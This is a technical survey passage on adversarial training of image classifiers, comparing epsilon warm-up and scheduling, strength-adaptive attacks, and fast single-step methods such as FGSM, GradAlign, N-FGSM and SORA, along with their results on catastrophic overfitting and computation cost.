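Weakening the attacks on easy images lowers accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.7 points, although accuracy under PGD-20 rises slightly. This closely matches what Pang and colleagues found for friendly training.

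Strengthening the attacks on hard images raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.6 points and lowers clean accuracy by 5.7 points. That gain comes from the best of 19 settings, only eight of which beat constant training. At the last epoch the advantage is 4.3 points, so the method does reduce robust overfitting. But saving the best checkpoint gives constant training most of that benefit without the longer attacks.

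The pattern is the same when training also perturbs the model's weights, another remedy for robust overfitting. In that setting, stronger attacks on hard images raise AutoAttack accuracy from 49.96% to 50.67% and lower clean accuracy by two points. In the abstract of the 2026 journal version of *Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues claim a substantial improvement over standard training. The 2022 figures support that claim for the last epoch, but not for the best checkpoint.

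### A separate radius for every image

Other methods store or estimate a radius for each image. In *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019), Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman adjust each image's radius according to whether PGD finds a misclassified version of it. The average radius settled at about 11/255, above the usual 8/255, and the radii varied more as training went on. Max-margin adversarial training instead searches for the smallest perturbation that fools the model and trains the model to require a larger one.

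RobustBench lists the max-margin model at 84.36% clean accuracy and 41.44% under AutoAttack. The original PGD model reaches 44.04% under AutoAttack, but it uses a larger network. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) also notes that max-margin training failed to beat standard adversarial training under strong attacks. That paper proposes a fixed formula, which requires no search, to give larger perturbation radii to images on which the model already resists attacks.

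At a fixed radius, stopping early mainly raises clean accuracy and reduces the number of passes, but lowers robustness. Larger perturbations on resistant images can restore some robustness, but they lower clean accuracy and often require more computation. It is still unclear whether early stopping balances these effects better than simpler options. Constant PGD with fewer steps or a smaller radius would also raise clean accuracy, but neither Zhang and colleagues nor Pang and colleagues tuned such a baseline to match friendly training's clean accuracy and then compared the two under AutoAttack.

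## Raising the size of the perturbation during training

Friendly and strength-adaptive training choose the attack separately for each image. A simpler schedule, called ε warm-up, uses the same perturbation radius ε for every image and raises it during the first part of training, usually from zero to the target. Warm-up does not by itself reduce the number of forward and backward passes. Researchers use it mainly because a large ε can keep a network from learning much at the start.

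### Why a large radius makes early training hard

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, studied how ε changes the loss as a function of the model's weights. Their simplest example has one input, x = 1, one weight θ, and the loss log(1 + exp(θx)). Without an attack, the loss falls steadily as θ becomes more negative. An attacker can move x anywhere between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The most damaging choice is 1 + ε if θ is positive and 1 − ε if θ is negative, so it changes abruptly at θ = 0. The slope of the loss there is half the attacked input:

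| ε | Slope just below θ = 0 | Slope just above θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1.2 | −0.1 | 1.1 |

With ε = 0.6, both slopes are positive, so gradient descent still pushes θ in the right direction. With ε = 1.2, the loss rises on both sides of zero, so the best weight is θ = 0, which makes the model's output independent of its input. Liu and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers with three or more classes and ε above some threshold, setting every weight to zero also minimises the worst-case loss.

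The proof does not cover deep networks. For those they derive a bound on how much the gradient of the worst-case loss can differ between two settings of the weights:

$$\|\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_1)-\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\| \le L_{\theta\theta}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + 2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$$

The constants L_θθ and L_θx describe how quickly the gradient changes with the weights and with the input. The first term shrinks to zero as the two settings of the weights approach each other, but the second does not. A tiny weight update can therefore change the gradient abruptly if a different perturbation becomes the worst one, and a larger ε permits a larger jump.

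This is only an upper limit, so they also measured what happens in practice. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with ε between 0 and 8/255. During the first 2,000 weight updates, a larger ε gave smaller gradients, and the weights moved away from their starting point more slowly. During the last 2,000 updates, a larger ε instead gave larger gradients, so the weights kept moving instead of settling, and the loss curved more sharply around the final weights.

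### Warm-up from random weights

Liu and colleagues tried a linear and a cosine warm-up over D epochs. At epoch d, the radius is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{lin}}(d) = \varepsilon_{\min} + (\varepsilon_{\max}-\varepsilon_{\min})\frac{d}{D}$$

$$\varepsilon_{\cos}(d) = \varepsilon_{\min} + \frac{\varepsilon_{\max}-\varepsilon_{\min}}{2}\Big(1-\cos\frac{\pi d}{D}\Big)$$

If ε rises from 0 to 8/255, the linear version reaches 2/255 after a quarter of the warm-up and the cosine version reaches 1.2/255. Both reach 4/255 halfway through. The program caps ε at the target and replaces negative values with zero, so a negative ε_min adds a clean phase at the beginning.

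The periodic schedule repeats the warm-up by dividing 200 epochs of CIFAR-10 training into periods of 100, 50 and 50 epochs and resetting ε and the learning rate at the start of each. The program saves a model at the end of every period, and the three models classify test images as an ensemble. Training takes no extra passes, but each prediction takes three forward passes instead of one.

The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy under 100 steps of APGD, AutoAttack's version of PGD:

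| Network | Constant ε | Cosine warm-up | Linear warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, single model | 71.75% / 41.82% | 74.94% / 42.17% | 76.44% / 42.26% |
| VGG, three models | 71.67% / 44.55% | 76.09% / 45.56% | 78.12% / 45.68% |
| ResNet-18, single model | 81.38% / 42.74% | 81.57% / 43.84% | 81.45% / 44.31% |
| ResNet-18, three models | 79.00% / 49.71% | 80.10% / 50.29% | 79.74% / 50.27% |

For a single ResNet-18, warm-up raises robust accuracy by 1.1 to 1.6 points. Resetting the learning rate and combining three models raises it by 7.0 points even when ε stays constant, and adding warm-up then raises it by only 0.6 more. Most of the periodic schedule's benefit therefore doesn't come from changing ε. For VGG, an older design, warm-up mainly improves clean accuracy. With a different APGD loss, the single VGG trained with cosine warm-up is 0.2 points less robust than the one trained with constant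 ε, although Liu and colleagues say that warm-up was better in every case.

Pang and colleagues found almost no effect when they raised ε from zero to 8/255 over the first 10, 15 or 20 of 110 epochs in a ResNet-18. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.44%, 48.17% and 48.48%, compared with 48.51% at constant ε, and clean accuracy rose by at most 0.3 points. Robust overfitting is one likely reason that Liu and colleagues got a different result. Pang and colleagues kept the best checkpoint of each run, whereas Liu and colleagues tested their single models after the last of 200 epochs. A warm-up shortens the time at full strength, which might help a model that has trained for too long.

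### Radii at which constant training fails

Warming up ε makes a larger difference when training with a constant ε hardly works. On MNIST with ε = 0.4, Liu and colleagues got good results with warm-up over a wider range of learning rates than with a constant ε. Warming up the learning rate instead did not have a similar effect.

Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, found that training on MNIST with a constant ε could not reduce the training loss enough once ε exceeded about 0.35. Changing the architecture, optimiser or learning rate made little difference. Two schedules that raised ε during training solved the problem. One trained a model at ε = 0.3 and then for five more epochs at 0.4, which gave 90% accuracy under PGD-200 at the larger radius. The other raised ε from zero by 0.01 per epoch and reached 91%. Both models classified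 98% of clean images correctly.

On CIFAR-10, only the first approach worked. Shaeiri and colleagues tried several linear and exponential ramps, but the models either overfitted or had poor robust accuracy. Training a model at 8/255 and then at 16/255 gave 32% robust accuracy at the larger radius, compared with 18% for a model trained only at 8/255, but it lowered clean accuracy from 87% to 75%. Starting from a model trained only on clean images did not work on either dataset.

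Their results at the largest MNIST radius also show how such a schedule can produce false robustness. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every pixel the same mid-grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing, which gives about 10% accuracy. Yet a model whose training ε was raised from 0.3 to 0.5 scored 80% under the attack used in its training. An attack with a thousand smaller steps reduced this to 30%, and one that used the gradient's actual values instead of its signs reduced it to between 14% and 20%. The same attacks did not significantly weaken the model at 0.4. A falling training loss at a large ε is therefore poor evidence of robustness unless the model is also tested with a stronger attack.

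### Vision transformers

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. They have fewer built-in assumptions about images than convolutional networks such as ResNets. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, tested a linear warm-up on XCiT-N12, a small transformer with 3 million parameters. They used 100 ImageNet classes and a target radius of 4/255:

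| Warm-up epochs | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 48.46% | 52.04% | 54.62% | 56.10% | 56.12% |
| Accuracy under APGD | 30.48% | 32.86% | 33.84% | 34.88% | 34.54% |

Twenty epochs of warm-up raised clean accuracy by 7.6 points and robust accuracy by 4.4. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that warm-up helps transformers because these models have to learn more about images from the data.

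The effect almost disappeared on the full ImageNet dataset. A ten-epoch warm-up raised the clean accuracy of XCiT-S12, a model with 26 million parameters, by 0.30 points and its accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.66 points, from 28.70% to 29.36%. Dropping heavy data augmentation, such as blending training images together or erasing parts of them, then added 9.42 points of robustness. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, added another 3.00 points.

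The small model may have gained more because it is small, as Liu and colleagues expect small networks to need warm-up most. But the amount of data also differed about tenfold, so we can't tell from these two tests whether model size or data explains the larger gain. The tests do show that being a transformer is not enough for a large gain.

### Fine-tuning ordinary pretrained models

Developers often fine-tune a published model, training it further on a smaller dataset for a new task. Almost all widely used published models were trained only on clean images. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) found in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* that adversarial fine-tuning of such models at a constant ε often prevents them from learning the new task. A Swin transformer that they fine-tuned on 100 aircraft types at ε = 4/255 recognised only 7.7% of clean test images.

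In ordinary fine-tuning, validation accuracy rises from the first epoch. With the perturbation size held at 4/255, it first exceeded 5% around epoch 10 on Caltech256's varied objects and around epoch 25 on Stanford Cars' 196 car models. It took more than 30 of the 50 epochs on the aircraft images. Ngnawé and colleagues call this a delay in task adaptation. Longer delays went with lower final accuracy (correlation above 0.9).

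They suggest that the delay lowers accuracy by leaving too few epochs for learning the task. But a difficult task could cause both the delay and the low accuracy, and they acknowledge that other factors may be involved. All of their runs lasted 50 epochs. If lost time is the main problem, a 100-epoch run with a constant perturbation size should recover much of the missing accuracy.

### Epsilon-Scheduling

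Their remedy, Epsilon-Scheduling, multiplies the target radius by a factor α that depends on the epoch t:

$$\alpha(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & t < T_1 \\[2pt] \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1 \le t < T_2 \\[2pt] 1 & t \ge T_2 \end{cases}$$

The curve changes slope at epochs T₁ and T₂, which are 12 and 37 in the main experiments. Training is clean for the first 12 epochs, then ε rises linearly over the next 25 and stays at the target for the last 13. With a target of 8/255, ε at epoch 22 is 10/25 of 8/255, or 3.2/255. Liu and colleagues' linear formula gives the same curve if ε_min is negative and ε_max is above the target.

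Ngnawé and colleagues based both values on the Swin transformer's results on aircraft, the worst case in their first experiments. Clean fine-tuning reached 90% of its final validation accuracy by epoch 11, and the average delay at constant ε ended around epoch 37. They used the same values everywhere.

They tested six pretrained models: Swin, ViT, ConvNeXt, ResNet-50, and a ViT and a ConvNeXt that had learned from images with captions by a method called CLIP. The five datasets were aircraft, cars, Caltech256, 200 bird species (CUB) and 120 dog breeds. A selection of the results, under ten steps of APGD, shows how much the effect varies. Each cell gives constant ε first and the schedule second:

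| Model and dataset | Target ε | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, aircraft | 4/255 | 7.70% / 73.80% | 4.80% / 32.00% |
| Swin, aircraft | 8/255 | 4.20% / 69.20% | 2.70% / 22.40% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt, cars | 4/255 | 2.80% / 90.90% | 1.60% / 74.10% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt, cars | 8/255 | 1.30% / 90.00% | 1.10% / 55.20% |
| Swin, Caltech256 | 4/255 | 79.97% / 85.43% | 57.16% / 56.39% |
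| Swin, Caltech256 | 8/255 | 68.87% / 80.27% | 38.10% / 38.67% |
| ResNet-50, Caltech256 | 4/255 | 67.47% / 76.55% | 40.02% / 34.74% |
| ResNet-50, Caltech256 | 8/255 | 53.59% / 67.56% | 26.78% / 23.01% |

On the aircraft and cars datasets, the schedule produces working models where constant ε produces nearly useless ones. On Caltech256, where constant ε already works fairly well, the schedule raises clean accuracy but can lower robustness.

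The order of the radii matters as well as their average. Ngnawé and colleagues also tried drawing ε at random between zero and the target at each epoch, which gives an average of half the target, the same as the two-hinge schedule over 50 epochs. But with random radii and a target of 4/255, the Swin transformer on aircraft reached only 30.1% clean and 7.9% robust accuracy. Large perturbations in the first epochs therefore seem to lower accuracy.

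### Expected robustness

Besides clean and robust accuracy, Ngnawé and colleagues report a measure of their own, expected robustness. It averages a model's accuracy under attack over all radii from zero to the target:

$$\text{Acc}_{[0,\varepsilon_g]} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon_g}\int_0^{\varepsilon_g} \text{Acc}_\varepsilon \, d\varepsilon$$

Here ε_g is the target and Acc_ε is the accuracy at radius ε. They attack the model at steps of 1/255 and join the results with straight lines. For a target of 4/255, this means adding the three middle accuracies to half of each end value and dividing by four. Two invented models show the calculation:

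| Radius (in 255ths) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Expected robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 68% | 55% | 42% | 30% | 55.0% |
| Model B | 68% | 60% | 52% | 43% | 35% | 51.6% |

For model A, the sum is 40 + 68 + 55 + 42 + 15 = 220, and a quarter of it is 55. Model A scores higher even though model B is five points more accurate at the full radius.

If the accuracy curve is a straight line, expected robustness is the mean of clean and robust accuracy. Real curves are nearly straight, so a point of clean accuracy counts about as much as a point of robust accuracy. This favours any schedule that raises clean accuracy more than it lowers robust accuracy. For the ConvNeXt on dog breeds at 4/255, the schedule raised clean accuracy by 9.5 points and lowered robust accuracy by 5.3. Expected robustness rose by 2.6 points.

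Ngnawé and colleagues consider the measure more realistic because some inputs will be unaltered or only slightly altered. That is reasonable if the size of perturbations varies for reasons outside the attacker's control. But an attacker who can use the full radius has no reason to use less, so accuracy at the full radius is then the relevant figure. The largest gains, on aircraft and cars, do not depend on the choice of measure, since the schedule also gave higher clean and robust accuracy there.

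### Where a constant radius does better

At 4/255, training with constant ε gave higher robust accuracy than the schedule in 9 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, all on Caltech256, birds or dogs. On dogs, the schedule lowered robust accuracy by 2.6 to 5.3 points for all four models without CLIP pretraining. At 8/255, training with constant ε failed more often, and the schedule had higher robust accuracy in 27 of 30 combinations in the full results, although the paper's text gives 28.

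Scheduling is also a doubtful choice if the starting model is already robust. A ConvNeXt with adversarial pretraining reached 62.0% robust accuracy on aircraft at a constant 4/255, but only 49.7% with the schedule. The schedule raised clean accuracy by only 1.9 points, from 78.3% to 80.2%. The three other robust models lost 5.6 to 8.5 points of robust accuracy on this dataset.

With the schedule, the ordinary ConvNeXt reached 78.4% clean and 38.0% robust accuracy on the same task. Its clean accuracy matched that of the robust model at constant ε, but its robust accuracy was 24 points lower. The schedule makes ordinary models usable for adversarial fine-tuning, but it does not replace robust pretraining where a suitable model exists.

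Most of these figures come from ten-step APGD, which is weaker than AutoAttack. Ngnawé and colleagues ran AutoAttack on only one of the six models, the Swin transformer, and only for aircraft and cars. The scheduled models' robust accuracy was 0.6 to 1.2 points lower under AutoAttack than under APGD, which suggests little gradient masking in those four cases.

### Why an abrupt switch fails here

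Gupta and colleagues' delayed adversarial training switched from clean images to full-strength attacks in a single step, and it worked on CIFAR-10. The same switch usually fails in fine-tuning. For the Swin transformer on cars at 4/255, Ngnawé and colleagues varied both hinges:

| T₁ | T₂ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (constant ε) | 60.20% | 31.90% |
| 5 | 5 (abrupt) | 64.20% | 29.50% |
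| 12 | 12 (abrupt) | 1.90% | 1.40% |
| 25 | 25 (abrupt) | 0.80% | 0.80% |
| 0 | 50 | 82.30% | 40.30% |
| 5 | 25 | 81.10% | 48.60% |
| 12 | 37 (main setting) | 84.70% | 43.20% |

After a switch at epoch 12, the model's accuracy fell almost to chance and did not recover in the remaining 38 epochs. A low learning rate probably explains why late switches failed on CIFAR-10, but it is a less convincing explanation here because the rate follows a cosine curve and should still be above 80% of its peak at epoch 12.

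A more likely cause is damage to what the model learned in pretraining. Ngnawé and colleagues found that clean fine-tuning lowers the clean loss but raises the loss on adversarial images. A longer clean phase therefore leads to a larger loss when full-strength attacks begin, and the resulting updates may destroy useful features before the model can adapt them. Increasing the perturbation size gradually keeps the loss smaller, which also keeps the updates smaller.

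A network that starts from random weights has no pretrained features to lose. On CIFAR-10 it can also learn under full-strength attacks from the beginning, so even if the switch undid all the clean training, 70 adversarial epochs would be enough to train it again from scratch. A network could not recover this way on the cars dataset, because the classes are similar and learning them depends heavily on pretraining. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it directly.

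Jumps between two non-zero radii seem safer. Shaeiri and colleagues moved models from 8/255 to 16/255, and *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* describes training at 4/255 until epoch 80 before giving each image its own radius. In both cases the model already has some robustness when the attacks become stronger.

The table also shows that which hinges are best depends on the purpose. Starting the ramp at epoch 5 and ending it at epoch 25, instead of 12 and 37, raised robustness by 5.4 points but lowered clean accuracy by 3.6 points. An automatic version needs no preset hinges because it starts the ramp when validation accuracy levels off and continues it until the last epoch. On cars, however, it lowered the Swin transformer's robust accuracy from 43.2% to 38.4%.

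### Passes

Ngnawé and colleagues used seven APGD steps in training, so constant ε takes 50 × 8 = 400 passes per example. Epsilon-Scheduling takes 12 + 38 × 8 = 316 passes, 21% fewer, if the program skips the attack while ε is zero. If the program runs the attack with a radius of zero, both methods take 400 passes. In either case, the schedule's advantage on difficult tasks does not come from extra compute.

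A schedule could reduce computation further by using fewer steps while ε is small. *Adversarial Training with Complementary Labels* (2022) tests this on training data whose labels name a class that the image does not belong to. It compares a warm-up that keeps the number of steps fixed and scales the step size with ε to one that keeps the step size fixed and uses fewer steps when ε is smaller. The two performed about equally well, although the second made training unstable in some runs. Using fewer steps at small ε would reduce the total for Epsilon-Scheduling from 316 passes to about 240, but the effect on fine-tuned models is unknown.

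## Single-step training and the repairs that keep it from collapsing

Epsilon-Scheduling averages about six passes per example over a training run. Some constant-strength methods train a robust model with one or two passes per example, so a schedule meant to save computation has to beat them as well as PGD-10. The weakness of these methods is catastrophic overfitting, and most research on them since 2020 has been about how to prevent it.

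### Free adversarial training

Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, avoid separate attack passes by computing the input and weight gradients together. Their method uses each batch m times in a row:

1. Run the perturbed images x + δ forward and backward through the network, and compute the gradients for the weights and for the images.
2. Update the weights with the first gradient.
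3. Add ε times the sign of the second gradient to δ, and cut any entry outside the range from −ε to ε back to the limit.
4. After m repetitions, load the next batch but keep δ as its starting perturbation.

To hold the total cost at that of clean training, they divide the number of epochs by m. With m = 8, a budget of 200 epochs allows only 25 trips through the data. The network therefore sees the same images many times in succession, and a large m lowers clean accuracy. These are their CIFAR-10 results for a WideResNet:

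| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.83% | 41.15% | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 |
| PGD-7 | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

Free training with m = 8 matched the robustness of the PGD-7 model from Mądry's group in a seventh of the time. On CIFAR-100 it was more accurate than PGD-7 training on clean images (62.1% against 59.9%) and under PGD-20 attack (25.9% against 22.8%). Shafahi and colleagues also used it to train a robust ImageNet model in two days on four GPUs, when other groups were using 53 or 128.

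### Fast adversarial training

Wong and colleagues suspected that free training works mainly because its perturbation does not start at zero. They returned to FGSM and gave it a random start:

$$\delta = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big(\eta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y))\big), \qquad \eta \sim \text{Uniform}(-\varepsilon, \varepsilon)$$

Small changes to the start and the step size α decide whether this works. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, under a PGD attack with 50 steps and 10 restarts:

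| Training attack | Clean | PGD-50 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from the previous batch's perturbation, step 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD-7 | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Wong and colleagues' PGD-7 model was 4.6 points more robust than their best FGSM model, although they describe their FGSM method as equally effective. The PGD-7 model took 69 minutes to train, compared with 12 for the FGSM model. FGSM training can still produce genuine robustness. On MNIST, they used a solver that computes exact robustness for small networks. At ε = 0.1, it certified 96.8% of test images for FGSM training and 96.7% for PGD.

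Much of the speed comes from the learning rate schedule. The rate rises linearly from zero to a maximum over the first half of training and falls back to zero over the second, which cuts the number of epochs from hundreds to tens. Half-precision arithmetic shortens each epoch. With both changes, FGSM training reached 45% robust accuracy in 15 epochs and 6.3 minutes, using 30 passes per example. PGD-7 needed 10 epochs, 17.5 minutes and 80 passes per example, and free training needed 80 epochs, 17.4 minutes and 80 passes.

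The original PGD-7 code took 4,966 minutes on the same machine, so the total speed-up is almost 800-fold. But replacing PGD-7 with FGSM accounts for a factor of only 2.8. The remaining factor of 284 comes from a shorter schedule, faster arithmetic and a smaller network, all of which PGD training can use too.

On ImageNet, FGSM training took 12 hours and free training took 52. Robust accuracy was almost equal at ε = 2/255 (43.4% for FGSM and 43.3% for free training) and slightly lower for FGSM at ε = 4/255 (30.2% and 31.1%). FGSM's clean accuracy was 3.5 points lower at ε = 2/255 and 5.0 points lower at ε = 4/255. The FGSM run also used smaller images in the early epochs, so the attack accounts for only part of the time difference.

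### How the collapse happens

FGSM finds the worst permitted image exactly when the loss is locally linear, meaning that its gradient is the same throughout the permitted region. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, measured how nearly this holds with a quantity they call gradient alignment:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

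Here η is random noise of up to ε per pixel value. An alignment of 1 means the gradient has the same direction at both points, and 0 means the two directions are unrelated.

In one experiment, a ResNet-18 was trained with FGSM at 8/255. For about 23 epochs, FGSM was nearly as strong an attack as PGD, and the loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than under FGSM. Then, within one epoch, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 and accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

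A feedback loop probably drives the collapse. FGSM moves every pixel value by exactly ε, so training tests the model at only one distance from each image. The model can lower its loss there by bending the loss surface, the shortcut that Tramèr and colleagues described. This weakens the next attack, so training no longer discourages further bending, and the model ends up training on nearly harmless images.

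Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, found direct signs of this in a collapsed model trained at 8/255. The model had high accuracy under FGSM steps of 6/255 but low accuracy under steps of 2/255, although a smaller change should be easier to resist. They call this epsilon overfitting.

Even small networks can collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network with a single layer of four filters, one of which had become an edge detector that strongly amplified noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not trace the collapse to particular filters in deep networks.

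Training does not reverse the damage, and Pan (2026) suggests why in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*. Pan saved a network's weights every 100 batches during FGSM training. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan also measured training loss and robustness along a straight line from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. Along this line, the loss changed by at most 7.5%, but robustness fell by 69% to 77%. Almost nothing in the training loss therefore pushes gradient descent back toward the robust weights.

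Two other papers describe the collapse differently. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens it to a backdoor, in which a model learns to respond to a hidden trigger. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the model forgets features that several classes share. Both accounts are compatible with a breakdown of local linearity, because they concern what the model learns, not the shape of its loss function.

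### Detecting a collapse in time

Wong and colleagues ran PGD on a small batch of training images during training and stopped training when accuracy on it suddenly fell. This preserved some robustness in a model trained using FGSM without a random start, but the model reached only 71.1% clean and 38.9% robust accuracy because training ended too early.

The test attack also has to be strong enough to reveal the collapse. In Pan's experiment, accuracy against a three-step PGD attack with steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while PGD-10 was defeating the model.

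Teymourian and colleagues propose a signal that needs less computation, PertAlign, which is the cosine between the input gradient that the attack uses and the input gradient at the attacked image. The weight update already runs a backward pass at the attacked image, so PertAlign adds almost no computation. In one FGSM run, it began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. A check at the end of each epoch could easily miss a warning that short.

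### Why a random start helps, and where it stops helping

Wong and colleagues thought random starts help by exposing the model to more varied perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by pushing every PGD perturbation to a corner of the permitted region, where each pixel value has changed by exactly ε. The trained model still matched the robust accuracy of one trained with ordinary PGD-10, so PGD training does not need that variety.

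They argue instead that the random start makes the perturbation smaller, and that a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. Before clipping to valid pixel values, the root-mean-square change per value is

$$\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}$$

For α = 1.25ε, this is 0.89ε, or about 7/255 when ε is 8/255. FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start reached 45.4% robust accuracy with early stopping, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start.

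A smaller perturbation only moves the collapse to a larger ε. In their CIFAR-10 runs, plain FGSM worked up to ε = 6/255, and the random start extended this to 9/255. At 10/255, robust accuracy was zero. Free training and PGD-2 also collapsed, at larger radii. On ImageNet, however, the random-start version collapsed at 6/255 after three epochs while plain FGSM did not, though they did not repeat this over several random seeds.

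### GradAlign

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's repair, GradAlign, adds a penalty for low gradient alignment to the FGSM loss:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}}, y) + \lambda\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the cosine depends only on the gradients' directions, shrinking the gradients does not reduce the penalty.

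GradAlign prevented collapse at every radius tested, from 1/255 to 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and up to 12/255 on SVHN. Further CIFAR-10 runs at 24/255 and 32/255 also did not collapse, and neither did training for 200 epochs. But the method did not prevent robust overfitting, and training beyond 30 epochs slightly lowered robust test accuracy.

The penalty contains gradients, so the weight update has to differentiate through a gradient computation, a procedure called double backpropagation. This made training about three times as slow as FGSM. Each update therefore takes roughly as long as six passes, about the same as PGD-5. Training is still faster than with PGD-10, but it loses most of FGSM's speed advantage.

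### N-FGSM

De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues avoided that cost in *Make Some Noise* (2022). Their N-FGSM starts from stronger noise and omits the final clipping to the radius ε:

$$\eta \sim \text{Uniform}(-k\varepsilon, k\varepsilon), \qquad x' = x + \eta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y))$$

The noise factor k is greater than 1. With k = 2 and α = ε, for example, a pixel value can change by up to 3ε. If the noise is unrelated to the gradient's signs, the root-mean-square change is √(k²ε²/3 + α²), or 1.53ε in this example.

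N-FGSM therefore makes larger perturbations than plain FGSM, yet training with it collapses less often, so perturbation size cannot fully explain why noise helps. Teymourian and colleagues emphasise variation in size and direction, which prevents the model from fitting one fixed distance. This need not conflict with the corner experiment, because PGD finds damaging images without such variety, while a single-step attack may need it.

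In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compare more than twenty fast methods using the same networks and training settings and no extra data. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, N-FGSM needs only two passes to score 47.8% under AutoAttack, about the same as GradAlign's 48.0%.

N-FGSM's safe range depends on the data as well as on ε. At the same ε of 8/255, Teymourian and colleagues' N-FGSM model scored only 1.9% under AutoAttack on PathMNIST, a set of medical images with fine textures. A search over settings found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and the standard datasets.

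### Letting the loss surface set the step

SORA, the method that Teymourian and colleagues propose, shortens its single step when the loss surface bends. Let g be the input gradient before the step and g′ the gradient after it. The program keeps a running average v of

$$\frac{\mathrm{sign}(g)^{\top} g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

This ratio is 1 if the gradient has not changed. The largest step for the next batch is then

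$$\alpha^* = \min\Big(2\varepsilon,\; \frac{0.02}{1-v}\Big)$$

and each pixel value gets a random step between zero and α*. If v is 0.5, α* is 0.04, or about 10/255. At ε = 8/255, it reaches its maximum of 16/255 once v exceeds 0.68. Both gradients come from passes that FGSM training already makes, so SORA still takes about two.

On PathMNIST, SORA reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 35.5% under AutoAttack. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, it reached 57.3% clean accuracy and 18.6% under AutoAttack, compared with 49.4% and 15.5% for N-FGSM. Without the adaptive step, SORA's accuracy under PGD-10 on PathMNIST fell from 45.6% to 17.2%.

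SORA is a schedule because it changes attack strength based on the state of the model. On CIFAR-10, however, it used the maximum step size for almost the whole run, so adaptation could not have contributed much there.

### Making each attack cheaper

Zhan, Wang and Xiong (2025), in *Accelerating Adversarial Training on Under-Utilized GPU*, reduce training time without reducing the number of passes. A powerful graphics card often spends more time starting an attack on a small batch than computing it. Their method, Attack Rider, therefore attacks several batches at once and then updates the weights on each batch separately. If b batches fit into the time of one, the speed-up is

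$$\frac{b(\sigma+1)}{\sigma+b}$$

where σ is the time of one attack divided by the time of one weight update. For PGD-10, σ is about 10. On four high-end cards, six batches of CIFAR-10 images fit for a ResNet-18, which gives a theoretical speed-up of 4.1. N-FGSM has σ near 1 and would gain a factor of 1.7.

When the model reaches the last of the six batches, it trains on adversarial images built against weights that are five updates old, but slightly outdated attacks seem to do little harm. The largest measured speed-up on CIFAR-10 was 3.45 times, for a method that attacks only the images near the decision boundary. With a large WideResNet on a single GPU, there is no speed-up because one batch already uses the GPU fully.

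Hou, Gao and Liu (2026), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, reduce the computation within PGD steps. Many layers' inputs change very little from one step to the next, so their attack recomputes a layer only if its input has changed by more than a threshold, and otherwise reuses the old output. They claim that adversarial training with this attack achieves comparable results with 30% of the original computation.

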